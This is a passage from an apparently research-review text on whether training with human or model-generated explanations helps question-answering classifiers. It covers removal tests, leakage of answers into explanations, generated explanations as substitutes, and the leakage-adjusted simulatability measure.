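I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where t is any function and I measures shared information. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCuR*, use a related fact about models that reason over images. If a text S is computed entirely from the input X, then I(Y; S | X) = 0, so S adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X. A hint based on the correct answer does add something, because the answer isn't part of the input.

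The same applies when X is the question, Y the answer and S the explanation. In the worked example, the average loss is 1.28 with the question alone and 0.154 when the gold explanation is added. Much of that improvement comes from the annotator having seen the answer, and a generator can't recover it by rewording the question. Random variation in what the generator writes doesn't help either, since it has no connection to the answer.

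This argument assumes a reader who can extract everything the question implies, and real models can't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains the same information as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set of predictors, V, that the reader is able to use:

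I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, without X in the first term and with it in the second. Computation can increase this quantity, as decryption does. Jiang and colleagues built their RORA score on a version of this quantity.

A generated explanation can therefore help a weaker model by supplying facts it lacks or reasoning steps it would have missed, but only within the limits of the generator's own knowledge and reasoning. Sun and colleagues used T5-Base both to generate explanations and to choose answers, and trained both models on the same questions, so the generator had little knowledge that the answering model lacked. Two such models will also tend to fail on the same questions. The worked example assumes that their errors are independent, so it overstates how often a generated explanation could correct the answering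 model.

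## What happens when the explanation is removed at inference?

A model trained with explanations eventually has to answer questions without them. In the worked example, it would score 57% without explanations if it had fully learned to use the question, and 20% if it had learned nothing from the question. Sun and colleagues tested this by training T5-Base with an explanation beside every question. They then tested it on new questions, once with the human explanation and once with only the question and options. For comparison, they trained a question-only model on the same training questions.

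| Explanations | Question-only model | Trained with explanations, tested without | Trained and tested with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | 70.88% | 64.67% | 81.51% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 57.00% | 48.24% | 78.46% |
| ECQA, sentences shuffled | 57.00% | 38.08% | 96.56% |
| ECQA, original order | 57.00% | 31.44% | 97.79% |

In every row, the model trained with explanations did worse without them than the question-only model. The largest fall was on ECQA in its original order, where accuracy dropped from 97.79% to 31.44%. The same network trained only on questions scored almost 26 points higher than that. The model trained with explanations still did better than guessing, so it had kept some ability to answer from the question.

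Each figure comes from a single training run and is measured on 783 test questions for QuaRTz and 1,221 for the others. With so few questions, a difference between two models can easily be off by two points. The ECQA losses are far too large to be due to chance, but the six-point difference on QuaRTz is less certain.

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, also found a loss when they made the same comparison with T5-Base, using a different input layout and averaging three training runs per setting. On ECQA, the question-only model scored 56.6%, while the model trained with explanations scored 36.0% when tested without them. On the three-option version of CoS-E, the figures were 67.9% and 63.4%.

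Yao and colleagues also varied the number of training questions. A model trained on about 760 ECQA questions with explanations already scored 98% when it was given explanations at test time, so it had little left to learn from the other 6,800. Adding those questions raised the accuracy of a model trained on questions alone from 47.8% to 56.6%. But when the model trained with explanations was tested without them, its accuracy fell from 39.3% to 36.0% with the extra questions. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern.

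Removing the explanations at inference did less harm on CoS-E. With a tenth of the training data, the model trained with explanations scored 59.4% when tested without them, slightly above the 57.2% of the model trained without explanations. It fell behind that model as the training data grew, but its accuracy kept improving, which suggests that it continued to learn from the questions.

### Do more helpful explanations cause larger losses?

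In Sun and colleagues' results, the explanations that raised accuracy most also produced the largest losses when removed. The gains over the question-only model were 10.6, 21.5, 39.6 and 40.8 points, and the corresponding losses were 6.2, 8.8, 18.9 and 25.6. We would expect this if a model learns less from the question when it is trained with a better explanation.

Four settings are too few to establish a rule, though, and three of them share the same questions and the same question-only model. The explanations also differ in length, not just in how much they help. Yao and colleagues found that ECQA explanations average about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and CoS-E v1.11 explanations about nine. Removing an ECQA explanation therefore changes the input much more, which could increase the loss regardless of how much the explanation helps.

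The order also depends on how one measures the loss. QuaRTz has two options, so guessing scores 50%, compared with 20% on the others. The loss is about 30% of the question-only model's accuracy above guessing on QuaRTz and 24% on CoS-E, which reverses their order.

The two ECQA settings make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in sentence order. Their gains are almost equal, yet the model trained on the original order lost nearly seven points more, so the size of the gain can't explain the difference. The position cue in the original order might explain it, since it is so easy to learn, but one training run per setting is weak evidence.

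### An unfamiliar layout

The model could also have lost accuracy because the input format was unfamiliar. Without an explanation, the input ends after the options, which never happened in this model's training. A model might respond badly to such an input even if it has learned the answer.

The reverse test, adding explanations only at inference, shows that T5-Base can be sensitive to a mismatch between training and inference. When Sun and colleagues gave correct explanations to the model trained without them, its accuracy fell from 57.00% to 46.11% on CoS-E and from 70.88% to 38.27% on QuaRTz, where it did much worse than guessing. T5-Base writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list, so it may sometimes have written something that was not an option.

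This effect varies widely between experiments. ECQA explanations lowered the score of Sun and colleagues' question-only model by about four points, but raised that of Yao and colleagues' model from 57.2% to 74.6%. One difference is that Yao and colleagues introduced the explanation with "because", while Sun and colleagues used the label "explanation". Yet when the two groups removed ECQA explanations from models trained on them, scores fell by similar amounts, 26 and 21 points. If layout were the main cause, these losses might differ more, although adding text and removing it are different changes.

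The content of an unfamiliar explanation also matters. On e-SNLI, Yao and colleagues' question-only T5 fell from 90.7% to 67.6% when it received explanations. The layout changed in the same way for every label, but the drop on neutral pairs was more than 40%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the negations common in the explanations for neutral pairs confused the model.

Carton and colleagues had raised this problem in 2020 for highlighted rationales. They noted that when a model trained on full texts is tested only on the highlighted words, it is unclear how much of the change comes from missing information and how much from the unfamiliar kind of text. In 2021, Carton and colleagues added that a model not trained on highlighted text will understate the highlights' value, while one trained on it will overstate their value because it can learn to exploit giveaways. They suggest that the true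 value lies between the two. For Sun and colleagues' CoS-E explanations, that would be between a loss of 11 points and a gain of 21, which is too wide a range to be much use.

### Separating the two causes

An experimenter could remove the information but keep the layout by leaving the explanation's label in the input and following it with neutral text of about the usual length. If accuracy then returned to the question-only level, that would show that the model had learned from the question and that the missing text had lowered its accuracy. If accuracy stayed low, the model had probably not learned much from the question.

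The neutral text could itself be unfamiliar to the model. Carton and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy differed depending on whether they deleted the words outside a highlight or replaced them with a mask symbol, unless the model had trained on such inputs. A careful test would therefore try several placeholders and include a comparison model trained with a placeholder beside every question. Mixing plain questions into the training data, as Sun and colleagues also did, reduces the drop in accuracy but can't separate its causes, because the model both gets used to the layout and has to learn from those questions.

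Sun and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the CoS-E explanations that neither leak the answer nor add knowledge, such as "This word is most relevant". This is close to a placeholder test, though they didn't design it as one, because these explanations fill the usual place in the input but offer almost no help.

| CoS-E explanation given at test | Questions | Question-only model | Trained on CoS-E | Trained on shuffled ECQA |
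|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,221 | 57.00% | 48.24% | 38.08% |
| Neither leaks nor adds knowledge | 533 | 45.97% | 57.97% | 39.40% |
| Leaks without adding knowledge | 547 | 46.80% | 96.34% | 91.77% |

With a useless explanation, the model trained on CoS-E scored almost ten points higher than with none, and matched the question-only model's score on plain questions. It had apparently learned to answer from the question about as well as the question-only model, and most of its loss when the explanation was removed came from the change in layout.

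The model trained on ECQA gained only about one point from a useless explanation, so the change in layout seems to explain little of its loss when the explanation is removed. This is expected, because nearly half of the CoS-E explanations are no help, while ECQA explanations almost always give enough information to find the answer.

The question-only model did equally badly with useless explanations and with ones that give the answer away. It seems to have been disrupted by the added text without using the information in it.

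These comparisons are rough because the 533 questions may be easier or harder than the rest, and some of their explanations may contain clues that the person sorting them missed. The ECQA model was also not trained on such short explanations, and might have chosen a wrong option when the explanation mentioned it. A proper placeholder test on all 1,221 questions would remove the doubt about difficulty and most of the others.

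### A model that lost nothing

Rajani and colleagues got a different result in 2019. A BERT model they trained with CoS-E explanations and tested without them scored slightly higher than a BERT model trained and tested without explanations.

| Study | Model | Dataset | Question only | Trained with, tested without | Trained and tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajani and colleagues | BERT | CoS-E v1.0, three options | 63.8% | 65.5% | 89.8% |
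| Rajani and colleagues | BERT | CoS-E v1.11, five options | 56.7% | 58.2% | – |
| Yao and colleagues | T5-Base | CoS-E v1.0, three options | 67.9% | 63.4% | 90.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | T5-Base | CoS-E v1.11, five options | 57.00% | 48.24% | 78.46% |

The gain on v1.0 is about 16 of 950 questions, which could easily be chance. A gain appears on both versions, but it is safer to conclude that BERT lost nothing than that explanations made it better. Even that counts against the idea that more helpful explanations always leave a larger loss when removed. Explanations raised BERT's accuracy by 26 points on v1.0, more than they raised T5-Base's on either version, yet without them BERT did no worse than the question-only model.

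T5-Base trained on the same CoS-E explanations as BERT but lost accuracy in both studies. The poor quality of many explanations might have protected BERT, since it couldn't rely on them every time, but it doesn't explain why T5-Base did worse. Neither does the number of options, because BERT gained with five and T5-Base lost with three. Training length doesn't explain the difference on its own, because BERT went through the data up to ten times, while the T5-Base models that lost accuracy went through it six times in one study and thirty in the other.

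The two networks also answer in different ways. Rajani and colleagues gave BERT a separate input for each option, containing the question, the explanation and that option. BERT scored each input and chose the option with the highest score. When they removed the explanation, the option directly followed the question, and BERT still had to choose one of the options. T5-Base reads all the options together and writes an answer, which may not match any of them. This might make it more sensitive to a change in layout, but no experiment here isolates the effect. A simple first check would be to count the answers that match no option. Another would be to make T5-Base choose the listed option to which it assigns the highest probability.

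### Removal tests on current models

Two experiments from 2026 gave much newer models worked solutions to mathematics problems, then removed the solutions. Both trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and an automatic checker rewards correct answers.

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a model that always saw the full solution. On the MMMath benchmark, it scored 95.2% with the solution and 33.6% without it. A second model, which received hints only after failing, scored 38.4% without them. The comparison doesn't include a model trained without hints, so we can't tell whether the first model did worse than such a model would have. During training, the first model soon earned high rewards with answers only a few tokens long, which suggests that it was copying.

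Phan and colleagues also ran a simulation that does include a model trained without hints. Each artificial problem requires a short series of correct decisions, and the model can either work through them or pick directly from 100 possible answers. The model trained without hints reached 74.2% accuracy, while the one trained with the full solution always visible scored 1.0% once the solution was removed, the same as guessing.

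That model also scored 1.0% on easy problems. The starting probabilities that Phan and colleagues give imply that an untrained model should solve roughly a quarter to three-fifths of those. Training with the solution therefore destroyed an ability the model started with, by teaching it to answer directly instead of working through the decisions. An unfamiliar layout can't explain the drop, because the simulation involves no text. But Phan and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into the simulation, so the result shows that such a collapse is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

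In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on problems that came with the first half of the solution, then tested them on the same problems without it. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct fell by 27.34% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 10.83% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Some fall was inevitable, because half a solution is a lot of information, and these figures compare each model with itself, not with one trained without hints.

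They then trained models on problems both with and without the partial solution, partly to make them less reliant on it. Alongside each model they trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers added to the network's internal activity at one layer. They report that adding it at test time recovered a substantial part of the ability that the hint had unlocked. The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't supply the missing half of any particular solution. It must instead recover something more general that the hint had triggered. Le and colleagues see this as a better way of reasoning that the plain question did not prompt, though it could also be a correction for the unfamiliar input.

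## What happens when a generated explanation takes its place?

A developer can train a second model to write an explanation for each new question. Kunz and colleagues tried this on ECQA and e-SNLI, with GPT-2 writing the explanations and BERT-base choosing the answers.

They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2. The single-task generator learned only to write explanations, while the multi-task generator also learned to predict the label through a separate output. Neither had the correct label in its prompt.

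On ECQA, BERT classified one option at a time. It received the question, an option and an explanation for that option, and had to output "justify" if the option was correct or "refute" if it was wrong. Kunz and colleagues took the option with the highest "justify" score as the answer. Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Explanations in training | Explanations at test | ECQA accuracy | ECQA macro F1 | e-SNLI accuracy |
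|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8% | 0.378 | 89.8% |
| Gold | Gold | 94.5% | 0.906 | 99.3% |
| Gold | Single-task generator | 25.3% | 0.514 | 84.4% |
| Gold | Multi-task generator | 23.1% | 0.489 | 84.3% |
| Gold, then single-task generator | Single-task generator | 46.0% | 0.631 | 86.6% |
| Gold, then multi-task generator | Multi-task generator | 46.8% | 0.634 | 86.3% |

The ECQA classifier trained on gold explanations fell from 94.5% accuracy to about 24% when given generated ones. That is close to guessing and well below the 33.8% of a classifier trained without explanations. On e-SNLI, the same change lowered accuracy by 15 points, to about five points below the classifier trained without explanations. Further training on generated explanations nearly doubled accuracy on ECQA but recovered only two points on e-SNLI, where the classifier trained without explanations still did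 best.

Differences in style between human and generated text are unlikely to explain the 70-point fall when generated explanations replaced gold ones at test. To check this, Kunz and colleagues trained two more ECQA classifiers on generated explanations alone and tested them on gold ones. The classifiers scored 52.2% and 47.9% on the gold explanations, compared with 40.6% and 46.9% on generated ones, so the change of style did no visible harm in that direction.

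### The hard step moves into the generator

A gold explanation leaves BERT with very little to work out. Many ECQA explanations for wrong options contain only the judgment that the option is wrong, such as "Poverty is not an appropriate option." To write a sentence like that for a new question, GPT-2 has to determine whether the option is wrong, which is the problem BERT was supposed to solve. BERT can then do little more than repeat GPT-2's prediction.

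One ECQA question describes a man mopping up after his overflowing toilet and asks where the toilet might be. "Apartment" is one of the wrong options, and the human explanation is "His toilet was not in the apartment." Nothing in the question rules out an apartment, so the annotator could write this only because the dataset listed another option as correct. The multi-task generator, without that information, defined an apartment as a place where people live, which looks more like a reason to choose that option.

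Macro F1 makes the failure look milder than accuracy does. It measures how well the classifier assigns each of the two labels to individual options, then averages the two scores. The classifiers trained on gold explanations scored higher with generated ones (0.514 and 0.489) than the classifier without explanations (0.378). But 0.378 is a weak baseline, since labeling each option by coin flip would score about 0.45 if one option in five is correct.

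The two measures can also be consistent with each other. If BERT labelled 57% of options correctly, did equally well on right and wrong ones, and in effect chose at random among those it labelled "justify", its macro F1 would be 0.51, but it would answer only 26% of questions correctly. This is because it would usually label one or two wrong options "justify" as well. Both figures are very close to the results with the single-task generator.

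Wiegreffe and colleagues found a smaller loss with T5-Base, which received all the options together. They compared their rationale-input model's accuracy with the question-only model's, and also tested the rationale-only model on the same generated text.

| Dataset | Question-only model | Question and generated explanation | Generated explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 89.32% | 89.11% |
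| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16% | 57.05% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75% | 48.98% | 45.45% |

The models in the last two columns had trained on gold explanations. On CoS-E, the one that received the question scored about 12 points lower than the question-only model and at most four points higher than the one that did not receive it, so it gained very little from the question. The ideal predictor in the worked example behaves similarly.

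The losses on CoS-E halved, to about six points, when Wiegreffe and colleagues used explanations from a self-rationalizing model, which could build its text on a predicted answer. Kunz and colleagues' multi-task generator also learned to predict labels, but through a separate output that did not feed into the explanation. Its explanations were no more useful than the single-task generator's.

### When the classifier sees only the explanation

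Camburu and colleagues built an e-SNLI pipeline in which one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. The best version labeled 81.71% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for a similar network that predicted the label directly.

The second network had scored 96.83% on gold explanations, so most of the pipeline's errors must have started in the first. The overall accuracy of 81.71% implies that roughly 84.1% of the generated explanations pointed to the right label, assuming that the second network infers labels from generated explanations as reliably as from gold ones and that its errors are split evenly between the other two labels. This is almost exactly the accuracy of the network that predicted labels directly. Generating an explanation first therefore seems not to have affected how accurately the label was chosen, and the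 pipeline then lost a couple of percentage points when the second network inferred the label from the explanation.

A loss of two points is much smaller than any loss on ECQA, mainly because this task is easier. A generator that picks the right label 84% of the time produces explanations that are mostly worth following, while a small generator is wrong about half the time on commonsense questions.

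### Training on generated explanations

Kunz and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on generated explanations teaches a classifier to tell reliable information from unreliable. Their ECQA results partly support this, since accuracy rose from 25.3% to 46.0% with one generator and from 23.1% to 46.8% with the other. Both final figures are at least 12 points above the accuracy of their classifier without explanations.

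That classifier was unusually weak, though, scoring 33.8% when question-only models in other studies scored about 57% on the same collection of five-option questions. The justify-or-refute task may partly explain the low score. Kunz and colleagues observe that the wrong options in ECQA are often plausible and just less likely than the right one, which makes them hard to judge one by one. The system's 46% accuracy is an improvement over this classifier, but it is about ten points below an ordinary question-only model.

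Sun and colleagues did start from an ordinary question-only model, which scored 57.00%, and accuracy fell when they added generated explanations. One T5-Base model wrote explanations for every training and test question, and another used them to answer. When the explanations in training and at test came from the same generator, accuracy was between 43.90% and 45.67%, whether they accompanied 5% of the training questions or all of them.

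This is surprising, because training on unreliable explanations should teach a model to rely on the question instead, as the predictor in the worked example does. Sun and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations added too much noise for the model to learn a clear signal.

Another of their results suggests a different cause. When they gave gold ECQA explanations to the model trained on generated ones, it scored 93.37%, only a few points below models trained on gold. It had evidently learned to follow explanations closely, which would be unlikely if half of those in its training data had been wrong. The training explanations may well have been more accurate than that, because the generator had already trained on the gold explanations for the same questions and could partly reproduce them. For the test questions, it had to work out the answer. If so, the second model learned to rely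 on explanations that were much more accurate in training than at test. An experimenter could check this by splitting the training questions in half and using a generator trained on one half to write explanations for the other.

### Correcting the record on CAGE

The best-known success with generated explanations is CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), which Rajani and colleagues introduced with the CoS-E dataset in 2019. They fine-tuned the original GPT on the human explanations and passed the explanations it generated to BERT. On the three-option questions, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%.

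Kunz and colleagues describe CAGE as a classifier trained on gold explanations and tested on generated ones, which would make it a direct counterexample to their result. They suggest that the results may differ because CAGE was better optimised, or because the CoS-E explanations were so noisy that they prepared BERT for the generated ones.

Rajani and colleagues' own account differs from this description. They state, and repeat in a caption, that GPT wrote explanations for both the training and validation sets and that BERT received the generated text in both. Another caption, which describes a group of results, including CAGE, as using CoS-E "during training", could have caused the confusion. CAGE did use the human explanations in training, but only to train GPT to write explanations, and BERT was then trained on GPT's text. CAGE therefore resembles the classifiers that Kunz and colleagues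 trained on generated text, and the two studies don't contradict each other.

The improvement also disappeared on harder questions with five options, where CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%. Here are the results from all three studies for classifiers given generated explanations in both training and testing.

| Study | Generator and classifier | Dataset | Question only | With generated explanations |
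|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajani and colleagues | GPT, BERT | CoS-E v1.0, three options | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| Rajani and colleagues | GPT, BERT | CoS-E v1.11, five options | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | T5-Base, T5-Base | CoS-E v1.11, five options | 57.00% | 43.90% |
| Sun and colleagues | T5-Base, T5-Base | ECQA, five options | 57.00% | 44.64% |
| Kunz and colleagues | GPT-2, BERT-base | ECQA, five options | 33.8% | 46.0% and 46.8% |

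On five-option questions, no system that used generated explanations did better than a question-only model of ordinary strength. CAGE's result on three-option questions is the only clear gain over such a model.

Some of BERT's mistakes in CAGE also came from relying too little on the explanation. Rajani and colleagues found that the generated explanation contained the right answer to many of the five-option questions BERT got wrong. One question was where to store spare linens near your socks, and GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens. "Dresser drawers" was the right option, but BERT chose another. They suggest that BERT may need more explicit guidance towards the relevant part of an explanation. BERT may also have learned to give explanations less weight because it saw GPT's mistakes during training.

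The generator didn't transfer to other tasks either. Rajani and colleagues used it to write explanations for SWAG, where a model picks the next event in a video caption, and for Story Cloze, where it picks the ending of a short story. BERT trained with these explanations scored 83.6% on SWAG and 89.5% on Story Cloze, slightly below the 84.2% and 89.8% it scored without them.

### A stronger generator

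A generator with much more knowledge than the classifier should help it more. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, tested this with four large language models, including GPT-4o mini. They instructed the models not to reveal or hint at the label, then trained and tested four smaller BERT-type classifiers with the explanations.

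On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's explanations raised the classifiers' average accuracy by 17 to 19 points, depending on whether its prompt included examples of human explanations. Explanations from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised it by eight or nine points. Human explanations raised it most, by 29 points. But on HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims with medical evidence, the generated explanations helped more than the human ones.

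These are large gains, but they again start from a weak baseline. If human explanations added 29 points, the classifiers can't have scored more than 71% without explanations, whereas T5-Base reaches about 91% on e-SNLI. Dhaini and colleagues trained on four-fifths of a sample of only 840 sentence pairs, while T5-Base trained on more than half a million. A large language model's pretraining already covers most of what such a small sample leaves out. Their generators also had no training on these pairs beyond a few examples in the prompt, so the explanations should have been about as reliable on the training pairs as on the test pairs. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of a stronger generator from the benefit of more consistent explanations.

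### Better ratings, same accuracy

In Kunz and colleagues' study, three of the authors rated gold and generated explanations for 200 examples from each dataset. To compare human judgments with usefulness to a classifier, the table gives the share of ECQA explanations that met each criterion, beside the accuracy of the classifier trained and tested with that kind of text.

| ECQA explanations | Support the label | Factually correct | Valid reasoning | Add information | Classifier accuracy |
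|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68.2% | 59.3% | 49.0% | 17.3% | 94.5% |
| Single-task generator | 51.3% | 44.3% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| Multi-task generator | 32.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% | 21.1% | 46.8% |

The raters found valid reasoning in the single-task generator's explanations almost three times as often as in the multi-task generator's, yet the classifiers did equally well with both. The single-task generator's explanations also scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to the human text (0.31 against 0.25). The raters agreed poorly with each other about the gold explanations but considerably better about the generated ones, so the gap between the two generators is probably real.

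Kunz and colleagues suggest that the new information the multi-task generator added may have helped BERT by providing context, even though 64% of the examples containing it were factually wrong. One ECQA question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and "painful memories" is a wrong option. The single-task generator wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling." The multi-task generator wrote an irrelevant sentence about a person who fears being embarrassed, which might at least have hinted at other answers.

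They didn't test this idea, and there is a simpler possibility. BERT may mainly use the explanation as a sign of whether GPT-2 favours an option, and a clumsy sentence can provide that as well as a sensible one. Results from the older e-SNLI pipeline are consistent with this. When Camburu and colleagues improved their generator, the share of explanations they judged correct in a sample of 100 rose from 49.8% to 64.27%, but label accuracy rose only from 81.59% to 81.71%.

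Ratings of leakage were no better a guide to accuracy in Sun and colleagues' study. Raters who could see the right answer judged that 40.83% of the generated CoS-E explanations gave it away, compared with 64.17% of the generated ECQA explanations. Accuracy with the two kinds of explanation differed by less than a point, though a model that simply followed the explanations should have done much better with ECQA's. The raters may have counted an explanation as leaking the answer whenever it mentioned the right option, even if it also made a case for another.

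### Random and misleading explanations

Giving a model an explanation unrelated to the answer shows how far it relies on the text regardless of content. Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) compared gold, generated and random explanations in *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts*. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 dissertation on situational understanding, reprints their numbers.

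The task is to assign the writer of a Reddit post about opioids to one of six categories, such as medical use, addiction or recovery. Annotators chose a category and, as the explanation, highlighted the shortest passage that justified it. Yang and colleagues trained T5-11B and the smaller DeBERTa on posts with these passages. At test time, they paired each post with the human-highlighted passage, a passage from another T5-11B, or a random sentence from the same post. Substance-use researchers had labelled 442 of the test posts, and trained crowdworkers had labelled the other 150.

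| Explanation at test | T5-11B, expert labels | T5-11B, crowd labels | DeBERTa, expert labels | DeBERTa, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained without explanations) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| Gold | 76.6% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 81.3% |
| Generated | 70.3% | 78.0% | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| Random sentence | 69.6% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 67.9% |

Replacing the gold explanation with a random sentence from the post introduces nothing false or new, because the model already receives the whole post. Every model still scored lower than the one trained without explanations, by as much as 12.6 points for T5-11B on the crowd-labelled posts. The models had learned to treat whatever passage appears in that position as the one that matters.

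The generated passages left T5-11B slightly below its baseline but raised DeBERTa three or four points above its own. DeBERTa is therefore an exception to the pattern on ECQA and CoS-E, which is plausible because its explanations came from a stronger model. However, the two networks have identical scores with generated explanations on both test sets, which is strange for such different networks and could be a copying error.

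How much an unrelated explanation lowers accuracy also depends on how the model was trained. *NILE* (2020) describes a system for the same task as e-SNLI that writes explanations and uses them to choose a label. When each pair of sentences received another pair's explanations, the main version's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, about the same as guessing among three labels, while a variant's fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. *NILE* treats the variant's stability as a weakness because it means that its predictions depend little on the explanations.

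Misleading explanations can be worse than random ones. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions so that they pointed to wrong answers. For a question about what can happen when a couple with money problems buys things, they changed the explanation to "buying more will alleviate stress". Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, or 15 fewer correct answers. A model without explanations scored 50%.

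### Unrelated explanations in a prompt

Current language models often receive explanations in the prompt instead of in training. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, and each can include an explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts with six such examples, then mismatched the explanations. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks included ECQA, e-SNLI and school mathematics.

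Swapping explanations between examples from the same dataset lowered average accuracy by four to ten points, depending on who or what had written them. Explanations from a different dataset lowered it by 7.5 points on average, and by between 2.9 and 11.3 on individual datasets. None of these drops was nearly as large as the one Kunz and colleagues found on ECQA. In this experiment, swapping the human explanations on ECQA changed accuracy only slightly, raising it by 0.2 points.

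The losses could still cancel out the benefit of having explanations. Dhaini and colleagues report an average of 76.2% on e-SNLI with human explanations. Replacing these with generated ones lowered the average by 10.6 points to about 65.6%, below the 72.4% that the models scored with examples that had no explanations.

This is a milder test than replacing the explanation of the question itself. The mismatched explanations belonged to the examples, whose questions and answers were still correct, and the models had to write their own explanation for the new question. The models also had not been trained for thousands of steps to expect the answer in the explanation. Dhaini and colleagues measured the losses against prompts whose examples they had selected for how faithfully a model's own explanations reflected its predictions, so some of the difference may come from the choice of examples and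 not from the mismatch.

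## When is reliance on an explanation a shortcut, and when is it proper use?

A model can do worse without explanations even when it uses them properly, just as a chemist does worse without a table of atomic weights. Whether its reliance is a problem depends on what it takes from the explanations and whether it will have them for new questions.

Some explanations name the answer. The explanation "Discount shop retail shop" lets a model choose "discount store" by matching words. Others supply a missing fact. A model given the fact that air can't stay in an object with a hole still has to apply it to the basketball in the question. Some systems are also designed to make the answer depend on the explanation. In Camburu and colleagues' pipeline, the network that picks the label receives only the explanation, without the two input sentences.

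### Facts that don't give the answer away

Only 59 of the 1,221 held-out CoS-E explanations supply background knowledge without leaking the answer. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy separately on this group and on each of the other three, always providing the explanation at test time.

| CoS-E explanation at test | Questions | Question-only model | Trained with 5% of explanations | Trained with all explanations |
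|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.68% | 59.89% | 71.19% |
| Knowledge and leak | 82 | 46.34% | 87.40% | 97.56% |
| No knowledge, no leak | 533 | 45.97% | 54.72% | 57.97% |
| Leak, no knowledge | 547 | 46.80% | 89.03% | 96.34% |

On the 59 explanations that supplied knowledge without leaking the answer, training with 5% of the explanations raised accuracy from 40.68% to 59.89%. That is a gain of 19 percentage points, or about 11 more correct answers out of 59. The 47.2% improvement that Sun and colleagues report is the relative gain.

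The 40.68% is also a poor baseline. Sun and colleagues describe it as accuracy without explanations, but the model was only trained without them. It did receive them at test, and the unfamiliar text probably disrupted it. Even where the explanations contained nothing useful, adding 5% of the explanations to training raised accuracy by almost nine points, so a similar part of the gain on the 59 questions probably comes from getting used to the layout. That leaves roughly ten points, or six questions, for the facts themselves. With all the explanations in training, the same subtraction leaves about 18 points, or 11 questions. These figures are encouraging, but chance can easily move a score on 59 questions by six points, and a few of the explanations still contain a clue that the sorting missed.

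The paper's abstract presents both the 47.2% and a gain of 57.14% for ECQA as controlled for leakage. But the ECQA figure matches the relative rise from 54.95% to 86.35% across all the shuffled explanations, most of which leak, so it isn't controlled for leakage.

QuaRTz provides better evidence that a model can use a fact, because its questions come in pairs that share a statement but have opposite answers. A model that used only the statement and the options would choose the same option both times and get one wrong. This shortcut therefore can't explain why T5-Base's accuracy rose by more than ten points when it was trained and tested with the statements. The model must have been combining the statement with the question.

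T5-Base needed many examples to learn to apply the general statements in QuaRTz. With statements beside 30% of the training questions (about 800), it scored 71.51%, barely better than the question-only model. On CoS-E, fewer than 500 explanations raised accuracy from 57.00% to 72.53%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but it makes sense that applying a general statement is harder to learn than copying an answer. The model trained on QuaRTz also did worse when the statements were removed, so a model can come to depend on a text that doesn't give away the answer.

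### Adjusting for leakage with LAS

Sorting explanations by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic measures. An obvious one is how much accuracy improves when the explanation is added to the question, but an explanation that just states the answer scores very well on it. Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for this.

LAS uses a network called a simulator, which tries to predict the answer that an explanation was meant to support. This may be a person's answer or another model's. The simulator makes three predictions: from the question, from the explanation, and from both. Hase and colleagues randomly hide the question or the explanation during training so that one network can learn all three. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer right from the explanation alone. LAS is the average gain within each group,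 averaged over the two groups:

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [c(x, e) − c(x)], over the n₀ non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [c(x, e) − c(x)], over the n₁ leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here x is the question, e is the explanation, and c is 1 if the simulator is right and 0 if it is wrong. An invented example with 100 explanations shows the effect of the adjustment.

| Group | Explanations | Right from the question | Right from both | Gain |
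|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | +35 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 62 | 88 | +26 points |

The plain gain is 26 points, but LAS is (35 − 10) / 2 = 12.5. LAS gives the group of 20 non-leaking explanations the same weight as the group of 80 leaking ones, so the score no longer rises just because most explanations leak.

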